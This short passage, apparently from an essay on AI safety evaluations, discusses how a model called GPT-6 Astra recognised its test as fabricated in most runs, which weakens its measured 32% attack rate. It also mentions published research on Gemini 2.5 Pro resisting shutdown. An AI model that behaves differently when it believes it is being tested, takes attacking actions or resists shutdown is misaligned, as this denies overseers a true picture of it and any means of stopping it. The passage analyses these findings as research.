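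In AISI's later comparison, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attack rate of 32% may therefore be a poor predictor of what it would do on the real internet. Evidence from its activations might show whether that belief affected its decisions, but OpenAI would have to produce this evidence or let someone else produce it. Goodfire's work inside the company could provide some, if its arrangement with OpenAI covers such questions.

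Google DeepMind has published extensively on interpretability, including on methods that worked less well than it had hoped. It published its behavioural study of Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown as research, whereas Anthropic put its internal findings on Mythos Preview in the same document as its account of the release decision, so readers can see how much weight the company gave them. OpenAI and Google may have internal evidence about their models that they have not released, so what a developer publishes is only a rough guide to what it has examined.
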